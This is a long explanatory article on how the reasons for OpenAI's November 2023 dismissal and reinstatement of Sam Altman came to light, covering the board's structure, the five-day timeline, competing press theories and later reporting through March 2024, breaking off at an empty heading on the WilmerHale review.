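# How the reasons for Sam Altman's firing became public, 2023 to 2026

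## The five days in November 2023 and the people involved

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that gained more than a hundred million users within two months of its release in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who had co-founded the organisation eight years earlier. The directors' only public reason was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them (the candour statement). They added almost nothing to it over the following days, while staff, investors and OpenAI's largest backer pressed them to reverse the decision. By Wednesday 22 November, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

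Fuller explanations have come out in stages since then, through newspaper reports, two books and eventually testimony under oath. People still disagree about what they show. The order of events is mostly undisputed, but it is hard to understand without knowing how OpenAI worked in 2023, because those four people could not have done what they did at an ordinary technology company.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

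Altman, Elon Musk and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The computing power for this research turned out to cost billions of dollars, so in 2019 OpenAI's leaders set up a for-profit arm to raise the money.

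OpenAI (2019) called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on questions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. All investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The for-profit's operating agreement also put the mission first. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that later pressed for changes to OpenAI's restructuring, has published the clause under which the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

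Investors in a start-up usually protect themselves by taking seats on its board, as Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain, and those seats give them a hand in hiring and firing the management. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, a good part of it in the form of computing on Microsoft's own cloud, and had no seat. Neither did the venture capital firms. Shareholders who dislike a board's decision can normally vote the directors out, but OpenAI's investors, Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis, had no such vote. (OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025, when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation.)

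### Six directors, four votes

The nonprofit's board had six members in November 2023. Three ran OpenAI day to day. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors, who neither worked for OpenAI nor held equity in it.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Joined the board | Voted to remove Altman | After 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and co-founder of OpenAI | 2015 | No | Chief executive again, no board seat |
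| Greg Brockman | President, co-founder and chairman of the board | By 2017 | No | President again, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and co-founder | By 2017 | Yes | Off the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | 2018 | Yes | Still a director |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | 2018 | Yes | Off the board |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 2021 | Yes | Off the board |

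The board had shrunk to six directors from nine in 2022, according to Fan and Nguyen, who reconstructed its membership from tax filings and press reports. Three directors had left in 2023, and the board had not replaced them. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, resigned in March to avoid conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, left that spring, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president.

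When the board had nine members, a majority was five votes. After three directors left, it was four, which the three independents and Sutskever had between them. Those four votes would have failed if two of the departed directors had stayed and sided with Altman. The independents also needed Sutskever, since three votes out of six is not a majority.

Four votes were enough, and the four directors acted without Altman or Brockman hearing of it. The bylaws help explain how. The January 2016 version, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) and held by California's attorney general, defined the directors as the corporation's "members" and allowed only members to remove a director. They could do so at any time and without giving a cause. If a majority signed a written decision, they didn't need to hold a meeting or warn anyone.

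Ordinary board business had tighter rules. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and a decision without a meeting required every director's consent. Four of the six directors therefore could not have dismissed Altman as chief executive without his knowledge while he was still on the board. But they could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board in writing. As the only remaining directors, the four could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

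This interpretation is based on the 2016 text, and the rules in force in 2023 may have differed. The 2016 version capped the board at seven, yet nine people sat on it in 2022, so the members had probably amended at least that clause. But the interpretation fits the known facts that a document had four signatures and two directors found out afterwards.

### From the signatures to the return

The four signed that document on Thursday 16 November, according to The Verge Today (2026). That evening they told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, about the firing. They wanted her as interim chief executive. Murati had grown up in Albania and worked at Tesla before OpenAI (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2023). According to Brockman, she was the only person in management besides Sutskever who knew in advance.

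**Friday 17 November.** Around noon San Francisco time, the directors told Altman, who was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix, on a video call that he was fired. He first responded by asking, "How can I help?", according to the account carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The directors urged him to support an interim chief executive, and he assured them that he would, but he changed his mind within hours.

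Brockman chaired the board but was not on that call, and Sutskever told him the news on a second one. MacLellan (2023) interviewed Evan Epstein, a corporate governance specialist, the following Monday for *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, and he reacted, "Wait a minute, the chairman didn't know?"

Within the hour, OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that Altman would leave both his job and the board, and that Murati would run the company while the directors searched for a permanent successor. Brockman would step down as chair of the board but keep his post at the company, reporting to the new chief executive. The directors wrote that they anticipated "a seamless transition". Brockman resigned the same day, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

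Microsoft had about a minute's warning of Altman's firing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had built much of the company's AI strategy on OpenAI's models, but he had no formal power to stop it. According to OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023), there was "nothing Microsoft, or any company executive, could do".

On **Saturday 18 November**, the day after the firing, news outlets reported that the board was discussing Altman's return under pressure from investors and employees. The directors had reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but a 5 p.m. deadline for them to do so passed without a deal.

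On **Sunday 19 November**, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Altman posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's pass. Murati, two days into her job as chief executive, was trying to rehire both men while the directors were looking for someone to replace her. More than one candidate reportedly turned the directors down. That night they settled on Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Murati returned to her old post, and Shear promised an investigation into how the board had handled the dismissal.

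Shortly before 3 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group, and that colleagues would come with them. He also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. Employees who resign en masse normally have to find new jobs, but OpenAI's staff now had somewhere to go together, with the same boss and the same supplier of computing power.

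In an open letter to the board the same day, OpenAI employees wrote that the directors had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company" and were incapable of overseeing OpenAI. They said they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a position for every OpenAI employee, and would do so imminently unless every current director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman came back. They suggested Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as the new directors. They also complained that the leadership team had asked many times for specific facts behind the board's allegations, and that the directors had never supplied any written evidence.

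Murati's name was first on the list and Sutskever's was twelfth. Sutskever had cast one of the four votes to fire Altman, and there would have been no majority without him. Now he was demanding that the whole board resign, himself included. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X that morning.

Published counts of the signatures vary, partly because people kept adding their names. An early version had been signed by 505 of about 700 employees. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 of 700, and Fortune reported more than 700 of roughly 750. The highest commonly cited figure is 745 of 770, or about 97 per cent.

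**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** Late on Tuesday evening in San Francisco, already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back as president. Taylor would chair a new initial board, whose other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the six previous directors to keep his seat.

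Altman did not get everything he had asked for. Neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat, and he accepted an internal investigation into his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale later carried out. But the directors who had wanted him gone had lost. The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting on McCauley's later testimony, dates her resignation to that month, after his reinstatement. If the public had learned more about the board's reasons during the five days from Friday to Wednesday, it might still have affected the result.

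### The share sale

A great deal of money also depended on the outcome, much of it due to go to the people who signed the letter. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees cannot simply sell them. Instead, the company occasionally arranges a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from staff. One was pending when the board acted. Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, was leading it at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation earlier in the year, and the parties expected to close within weeks.

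The firing put that sale in doubt, because a company that had lost its chief executive and was about to lose its researchers was not worth $86 billion. Thrive was among the investors reported to be seeking Altman's return. After he came back, the sale went ahead, and it was complete by February 2024 at a valuation that Fan and Nguyen put at $80 billion or more.

The signatories did not mention the sale in their letter, and nobody can say how much it influenced any one of them. Some had worked with Altman for years. Many were angry at how the directors had fired him, and a few hundred may have just wanted the company to survive. Still, employees with vested shares had a direct financial reason to want Altman back, and the board had given them only one sentence explaining why it fired him.

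On Wednesday the four directors had the same rules and the same majority as on the previous Thursday, except that Sutskever had changed his mind. But they had not persuaded the people whose cooperation they needed. Whether they could have done so depends on what the board knew when the four signed, and on when the public learned it. The disclosure lag for each fact is the number of days between the firing and the first public report of that fact.

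## What the press reported in the first week

OpenAI gave the board's reasons for firing Altman in two sentences of a company announcement. It said the board had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had interfered with the board's responsibilities. It added that the board no longer had confidence in him as leader.

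The board's statement about Altman's candour politely accused him of dishonesty but gave no example. Readers could not tell whether he had hidden money, a safety problem or a private deal, how often he had done it, or who had found out. The directors gave no dates for their review. They also wrote that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission" and needed new leadership, which may have meant that the mission was in danger, but they did not connect this with candour. They thanked Altman for his "many contributions". They gave no reason for removing Brockman as chair. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reprinted Brockman's account, in which the directors told him at the same time that he was "vital to the company".

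Boards often say little when they dismiss a chief executive, but they less often accuse him of misleading them without giving details, as OpenAI's board did. Over the next two days, three people with official positions tried to explain the firing further.

### Sutskever, Lightcap and Shear

At an all-hands meeting within a day of the firing, Sutskever denied that it was a hostile takeover. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, reported in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that Sutskever called the firing necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took him to mean that the company had been developing the technology too fast.

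Business Insider reported that Sutskever gave two examples to staff who wanted specifics. He reportedly said that Altman had given the same project to two people and had told two board members different things about what he thought of one employee. These are weak reasons for removing the head of a company worth $86 billion. Managers often assign overlapping work, sometimes on purpose, and many people soften an opinion for one listener.

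The second example looks more serious next to a report from December. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) cited multiple people who said Altman had misrepresented some directors' views to others while arguing that Toner should leave the board. This is also a case of telling different people different things about a third person, but here that person was a director whose seat was at stake. Employees in November had been given the example without names or a document.

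On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent the staff a memo, which Axios printed in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that executives had held "multiple conversations with the board" and could now rule out "malfeasance" as the reason, along with anything to do with how the company handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He wrote, "This was a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board."

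The directors had accused Altman of not being candid, while Lightcap's memo described a breakdown between Altman and the board, which could have been either side's fault. Because Lightcap mentioned his conversations with the directors, the memo read as if they had approved it, but they did not sign it or publicly confirm or correct it. Lightcap was also not a neutral witness. He told staff that the firing "took us all by surprise" and that he shared their concerns about the process, and by Sunday Bloomberg was reporting that he was among the executives pushing for a new board.

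He may still have accurately passed on what the directors told him. He denied that the company's practices were the reason for the firing, but a board could also fire a chief executive for misleading it about safety procedures or his own financial interests. Toner later accused Altman of misleading the board about both. So the memo could be literally true and still lead most readers to conclude, wrongly, that the dispute had nothing to do with safety or money.

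Shear, OpenAI's third chief executive that weekend, narrowed the possible reasons further on Sunday night. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he posted on X. He added that their reasoning was completely different, but did not say what it was. He also indicated that the directors supported commercialising OpenAI's models. His denial covers only a "specific" disagreement, which leaves open a general loss of trust in what Altman told the directors about safety. It is also unclear how much Shear knew, since people familiar with the situation said at the time that he had been unable to get the board's detailed reasoning in writing.

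By Monday, the official statements had ruled out crime, money, safety, security and privacy as reasons for the firing, but had given no specific reason instead. Newton thought that together the statements came close to exonerating Altman, and that his losing his job over unspecified miscommunications "didn't add up."

### Safety against speed

Bloomberg and the technology journalist Kara Swisher were among the first to report the theory that a split with the board led to Altman's firing. A person with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had clashed over how fast to develop the technology, how to sell it and how to limit the harm it might do. Kevin Roose of The New York Times heard from current and former OpenAI workers that the two men "could be too aggressive" about launching products. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s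 firing the biggest tech scandal*, collected these reports on Saturday afternoon and called the split "one leading early theory".

The Washington Post gave the theory its fullest treatment that day. Citing people familiar with the matter, *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) described a struggle between Altman's push to commercialise and Sutskever's concern for safety. Considerable circumstantial evidence supported this account. OpenAI had been hiring product developers aggressively. At its first developer conference, eleven days before the firing, Altman had announced a store for custom chatbots and a plan to share revenue with their builders. Some employees had complained over the past year that consumer products and revenue were crowding out the mission. D'Angelo had told Forbes in January that he saw no future in which OpenAI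 joined the five giants of the technology industry. The Atlantic's report that weekend on older divisions inside OpenAI also supported the theory.

The split was real, and the rest of this was probably true too. But the theory explained the firing as a disagreement about policy, while the directors had complained about honesty. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations from Altman, all four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information on subjects including safety.

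Reporters wrote about the speed of product releases, which mattered to the directors, but they mostly passed over the only charge the board had put in writing, that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. A director who thinks the chief executive is releasing products too quickly can argue with him and put it to a vote, but she can't know what she is voting on if she thinks he is giving her false information about the checks the company makes before a release.

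Toner is a party to the dispute, and her account came six months later. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment.

### Effective altruism

Another explanation concerned directors' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each charitable dollar. Some of its members put much of their effort into preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. Its reputation was very poor in November 2023. Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor, had been convicted of fraud two weeks before the firing.

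The Washington Post described Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism on Saturday. Both had worked for think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on catastrophic risks from AI. Toner had also spoken at effective altruism conferences. She held the board seat that had once belonged to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive. The foundation had put $30 million into OpenAI in return for a place on the board. Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found its competitor Anthropic.

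These are public facts from career histories, speeches and grants. The Post quoted nobody saying that the ties had caused the votes, and it is hard to see how they could have done so alone, since they applied to two directors and removing Altman took four. The Post grouped D'Angelo with the directors who cared more about existential risk than about building a business, but its evidence was his remark to Forbes, and he later sat on the board that took Altman back. Sutskever worried a great deal about superintelligent machines, but he had developed that worry as a researcher.

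The ties were also old. Both women had sat on the board for at least two years, and OpenAI had accepted Open Philanthropy's money knowing the foundation's purpose. The ties had not changed in the autumn of 2023, so they cannot explain why the directors acted in November.

Directors who took the risk of catastrophe seriously may have been more willing than most to put the mission ahead of a very valuable share sale. The label also made it easy for investors and staff to dismiss them as zealots. Before the firing, OpenAI's leaders had worried that the press would apply it to the whole company. Newton, more careful than most, described the movement's failings, said that its members had been right about how quickly AI would improve, and left open why the board had acted. The explanation also reached the opinion pages. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting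 Humanity* brought up a director's "deep ties" to the movement, but conceded that in the first days nobody, "not even the board", would say exactly what had happened.

### Chips, devices and other companies

Bloomberg reported that Altman had been seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a company that would make AI chips and compete with Nvidia. He had also courted Masayoshi Son, the chairman of SoftBank, about a hardware device he wanted to develop with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Sutskever and his allies objected that Altman was trading on OpenAI's name. Semafor reported that he was also raising a new venture fund. He already had Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes.

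Running several companies is accepted in Silicon Valley, and Newton noted that Steve Jobs had Apple and Pixar, and Jack Dorsey had Twitter and Square. But he thought Altman had an obvious conflict, because OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to develop AI cautiously and a chip company might speed up the whole field. He asked "what Altman told the board about any of this, and when".

Altman's outside ventures were real, but it is much less clear whether they influenced any of the four board members who voted to fire him, and nobody answered that question in the first week. Toner later named the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman legally owned, as an example of a financial interest he had not disclosed. None of the first-week theories included the fund. Reporters were looking for an undisclosed interest among his outside projects, and this fund carried OpenAI's name.

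### Sutskever against Altman

Ron Conway, a veteran investor, posted on Friday night that OpenAI had just seen "a Board coup" unlike anything since Apple pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. Fortune and the Post quoted him the next day. Brockman's post on X had made Sutskever look like the leader of the coup by describing him arranging the calls and delivering the news. Bloomberg added a motive, reporting that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October and that Sutskever had then taken his case to other directors.

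Brockman was the only named source, and he had just lost his board seat. Newton wrote that he "had officially lost the plot" when, on Monday, the supposed leader of the coup apologised for it and asked for Altman back.

Of the first-week theories, this one has held up fairly well about who did what. Sutskever was central. He had compiled documents about Altman and Brockman for his fellow directors (the Sutskever memos), and magazine coverage in 2026 revealed much more about them. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos by Sutskever, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

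The word "coup" fits the rest of the story less well. Sutskever did not take Altman's job, which the directors gave to Murati and then to Shear. He also needed the support of three independent directors, none of whom had a position at the company to protect. Altman's supporters can fairly say that an executive who has just lost ground to his boss is a poor judge of him. That is a reason to check Sutskever's evidence, but in November 2023 only a very small group knew the memos existed, so nobody else could check it.

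### Q*

The most dramatic explanation for the firing came from Reuters on Wednesday 22 November, after Altman had won his job back. According to the Reuters story, which TechCentral reprinted the next day, several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the letter to Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a research project whose model could solve some mathematical problems. The model was only at the level of schoolchildren, but one source said its success had made researchers very optimistic about what would follow.

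Two unnamed people had told the reporters about the letter. The reporters said that they had not seen a copy, that its writers had not replied to them, and that their sources did not specify which dangers the researchers had raised. They also said they could not verify what Q* was able to do. The two sources called the letter "one factor among a longer list of grievances". One of them said that Murati had acknowledged Q* and the letter in a message to staff. A spokesperson replied that Murati had alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

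It was easy to believe anyway, partly because of what Altman had said at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit the day before he was fired. He said he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back "the frontier of discovery", most recently in the previous couple of weeks.

The Verge contradicted Reuters almost at once. A person familiar with the matter told its reporter Alex Heath that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*, a blog post comparing the reports, noted that Heath had one source while Reuters had two. On 30 November, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger, a news website, that no letter had arrived and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About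 AI Breakthrough* (2023). An OpenAI spokesperson also told The Atlantic that researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's decision.

Of all the theories about why Altman was fired, the one about Q* has held up worst. People closest to the board denied that a letter from researchers had reached the directors, and Toner's later explanation does not depend on any breakthrough. Both sides could be right, if researchers wrote a letter that the directors never received. Counting the anonymous sources is of limited use, because some of them may be the same person talking twice. Two people who knew the project confirmed to The Atlantic that it existed, but doubted that it was anything to be frightened of.

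### The New York Times on a divided board

On Tuesday 21 November, the day of the deal, The New York Times published an article about the board, *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. In a blog post with the same title, Simon Willison called it the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation".

The Times reported that the directors had been quarrelling for more than a year, in part over who should replace departing members. Because they could not agree on replacements, the board had shrunk to six, and four votes were enough for a majority.

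In the weeks before the firing, Altman had also tried to remove Toner over a research paper that he considered critical of OpenAI. The Times had obtained an email in which he reprimanded her, according to the Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The rest of the newspaper's reporting came from "multiple unnamed insiders", as Al-Sibai put it in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*.

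The Times also reported, citing three people, that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic in 2021 had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to have Altman pushed out. They left after the attempt failed. If that is right, Sutskever was at least the second senior scientist to complain to the board about Altman, which makes it harder to attribute the firing to one man's hurt pride.

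The Times report came closer to the later record than anything else published that week. It examined how Altman dealt with the people who were supposed to supervise him, and it had one piece of written evidence. It did not include the accusation that Altman had told directors untrue things about each other's views while he was trying to remove Toner from the board. That accusation would have explained the candour statement. Without it, a reader could easily take the affair for a clash of personalities, and Al-Sibai wrote it up as "major beef".

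The press reported the feud only four days after the firing. But by then, on Tuesday, almost everyone at OpenAI had signed the letter demanding that the board resign, and the two sides were about to settle.

### Who was talking to reporters

For most of the week the directors said nothing in public. Toner declined to comment when Newton emailed her, and D'Angelo did not respond to the Post. Some of the anonymous sources may have been close to them, since someone was telling reporters about the arguments over safety, but nobody gave the board's side on the record.

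Press coverage named plenty of people on Altman's side. Brockman posted a timeline of the firing on X, and Altman reposted it. Axios and the Post both had Lightcap's memo on Saturday. OpenAI scientists showed the Post text messages in which they said they had "no idea" the firing was coming. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote that it wanted Altman back and would support him in whatever he did next. According to the dated briefings listed alongside The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, the Lightcap memo was news by 11 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday, and less than five hours later investors were trying to get Altman reinstated while he discussed starting a new company. On Sunday morning, the hedge fund Third Point, a Microsoft shareholder, complained about OpenAI's "stunningly poor governance".

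Much of this was sincere, and some of it came unprompted from people who had just lost a popular boss or stood to lose a lot of money. But there was also a campaign, and observant reporters noticed part of it. Newton wrote on Monday that Altman's posts were strategic and "cleverly coordinated with his many allies at the company", and that the board's silence had made him the hero of the story. Other reporters wrote that Microsoft and the investors Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital were working for his return. Bloomberg reported during the negotiations that a return would require the board to absolve him of wrongdoing, so the two sides were bargaining partly over what the public believed about his honesty.

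The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that after he was fired, Altman had gone back to his house in San Francisco and gathered a group that included lawyers, former colleagues, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Lehane urged him to speak out on social media. Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman also reportedly told Murati, who was then running OpenAI, that his team was doing opposition research on her and on the people who had removed him. Altman has said he does not remember telling her this.

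Readers in November 2023 would have judged some stories about the directors differently if they had known that Altman's friends were supplying material to the press. Negative information can be accurate, though, and anyone publicly accused of dishonesty is entitled to hire a publicist. Murati's position also looks different if the report is right that she had heard people were digging into her past. She was the first to sign the staff letter, and many people took her signature as the free choice of the board's own appointee.

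### How well reporters did

The coverage contained surprisingly few outright errors, given the speed. MacLellan made a minor one by putting Microsoft's announcement on Sunday morning instead of Monday. The claim that the board had received a letter about Q* looks false, which is more serious, but it came too late to affect the outcome. The reports on commercial pressure, Altman's other ventures and Sutskever's grievances mostly described real tensions, but some wrongly presented a background tension as the cause of the firing.

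Many reporters also said they did not know why Altman had been fired. Lichtenberg and Ivanova wrote on Saturday that the exact reasons were "still shrouded in mystery". De Vynck and her colleagues said questions remained about what had prompted the decision, and Axios observed that the board's silence left room for speculation. On Monday MacLellan wrote that the precise reasons "have not been verified" and that outsiders could hardly argue either way about whether the board was right. One of the academics she interviewed, Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University, thought the directors might have made the right call but undermined it by handling it badly.

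Reporters usually made these admissions in the body of an article, below a headline about a rift or a scandal. TechCentral ran the Reuters story under the headline "OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough", which didn't mention that the reporters had never seen the warning. Reporters who admitted that they didn't know the reason for the firing usually filled the rest of their articles that week with Altman's popularity, the value at risk and the strangeness of the board, because people were willing to talk about those subjects.

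Better reporting could have done only so much about this, because the strongest evidence was held by four directors and a few executives who would not show it to journalists. Newton wrote that the board "was never going to win a fight with" Altman, even if it had explained itself well. He may have been right, given how many employees were ready to leave. But he was guessing on Monday, when neither he nor most of the people signing the letter had seen any of the evidence.

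## What came out between December 2023 and May 2024

OpenAI's staff had complained in their letter that the board gave them no facts. Details of the firing began to appear in print nine days after Altman got his job back, and by Christmas a reader could have pieced together much of the board's case from half a dozen publications.

### The December reports

On 1 December, The New Yorker published a long article that was mainly about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In it, a person familiar with the board's discussions described the attempt to remove Toner. Altman had raised the idea with other directors one at a time. When they discussed this with each other, some felt that he had misrepresented them to one another as supporting her removal. According to The Decoder's summary, the source accused Altman of trying to play the directors off against each other. Altman reportedly conceded that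 he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. He saw the episode as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and thought some of the directors were inexperienced and intimidated by their responsibilities.

This accusation, which was missing from The New York Times's report of 21 November, had a disclosure lag of 14 days.

The following week, Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the directors had fired Altman because they could no longer trust him. When she left the board, she had posted only a farewell wishing the team and the incoming directors well. Robison (2023) observed in Fortune that Altman's name was "notably absent" from it.

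Bloomberg added much more on the evening of Friday 8 December, US time. Bloomberg Law's timestamp for the story is 12:36 a.m. UTC on 9 December, so it can be dated to either day. Bloomberg cited "multiple people familiar with the board's thinking", without naming them, who said the directors had begun talking about removing Altman earlier in the autumn, after months of worrying about how open he was with them.

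They also described the quarrel over Toner's paper in more detail. After Altman objected to it, Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and Altman reportedly worried that regulators might read a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems. That was a reasonable worry for a chief executive, but his alleged response is harder to defend. According to one person, he told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." McCauley disputed that description of her view. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations."

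Bloomberg also reported that during the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The directors were wary because an apology for one incident might make that incident look like the only reason for the firing, and they thought the problems went beyond it.

If that report is right, Altman nearly conceded the most specific charge against him while the outcome was still undecided. His offer to apologize doesn't prove the charge, because he may have been willing to say whatever would settle the dispute. But the directors' worry about the offer looks like a mistake, because an apology would have given employees one concrete fact during those five days, from the person they were most likely to believe.

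The Washington Post published its report the same Friday evening. Slashdot, a technology discussion site, reproduced much of it in *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told the newspaper that a small number of senior leaders had approached the directors that autumn. The leaders, some of whom managed large teams, alleged that Altman had been "psychologically abusive", set employees against each other and caused chaos and delays.

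The complaints prompted the directors to review Altman's conduct. They weighed the devotion he inspired in parts of the company against the risk of losing leaders who found him toxic to deal with. Several employees also said they feared retaliation. One told the board that Altman had responded to critical feedback with hostility and had undermined the employee with the team. The Post's sources called the complaints a major factor in the firing.

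A couple of days earlier, Time magazine had reported, in a profile naming Altman its chief executive of the year, that senior leaders had brought concerns about his behaviour to the board. The Post added how serious the complaints were and how frightened some staff had been. "Psychologically abusive" is a strong but vague phrase, and the directors did not use such language themselves. The story about critical feedback is the only incident described in any detail, and it comes from one employee, relayed by two anonymous people.

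OpenAI told Bloomberg that its senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman's return, and said this showed he was an effective chief executive, open to different points of view. This is a fair point, because it would be odd for executives who found him intolerable in October to all want him back in November. But frightened people might also have signed once he looked likely to win, and the signatures alone don't show which explanation is right. The Post reported that people identified as OpenAI employees described intense peer pressure to sign the staff letter.

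The New York Times followed on Saturday 9 December with a long narrative, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser syndicated. It reported that the four directors decided to fire Altman on a 15-minute video call on Thursday afternoon, voting one by one. The Times also reported that during the crisis the directors told OpenAI's executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. So at least a few senior people heard a blunter word than "candid" that weekend, but they were not given an example.

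Newton had asked in November what Altman told the board about his outside ventures. The Times partly answered this, reporting that the directors thought he had not been forthcoming about his plan for a chip company. It remained unclear whether he had hidden the plan or only left out parts of it. The newspaper also reported that Sutskever had threatened to quit after OpenAI promoted Jakub Pachocki, another researcher, which Altman's defenders could cite as evidence that Sutskever had a personal grievance.

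On Christmas Eve The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had lost the confidence of senior people at all three organisations he had led: Loopt, a location-sharing start-up; Y Combinator, a start-up incubator; and OpenAI. At Loopt, senior employees had twice appealed to the board about him, and he had kept his job. This history suggests that the trouble at OpenAI did not come only from a few directors' views on AI, but it is weak evidence about what he told those directors in 2023.

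These reports are less independent than they look. Bloomberg, the Post and Time all relied on people "familiar with the board's thinking". Only a few people fit that description, and the same two or three may have spoken to every newsroom. The reports' agreement shows that the board's side told a consistent story, but corroboration would have to come from someone outside the board.

### Murati and the complaints

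On 7 March 2024, 111 days after the firing, The New York Times cited sources who said that Mira Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had also taken her concerns to the board (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved*, 2024). She reportedly described how he would win colleagues' support for his decisions and undermine those who challenged him or took too long to decide. Sutskever had reportedly raised similar concerns, and the directors feared that he and Murati might leave.

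Murati responded angrily, telling staff that the anonymous sources were former board members who wanted to make her a scapegoat and save face. She wrote that her relationship with Altman was "strong and productive" and that giving him clear feedback was part of it. She said that the board had asked her for feedback and that she had told the directors what she had already told Altman. She also said that she had never supported their actions and had "fought the actions aggressively".

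She confirmed that she had criticised Altman to the board but denied that she had wanted him fired. The two accounts differ on who approached whom and on what she hoped would happen, and a person can criticise a boss without wanting the board to dismiss him without warning. Her confirmation was important because it was the first time a serving executive had said on the record that the directors had heard criticism of Altman from inside the management team.

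Employees who saw Murati's name at the top of the staff letter in November 2023 did not know that she had recently given the directors critical feedback about Altman. This information would have mattered much more then than when it came out. The December reports mentioned "senior leaders" without naming anyone, so readers could not have made the connection either.

### The WilmerHale review

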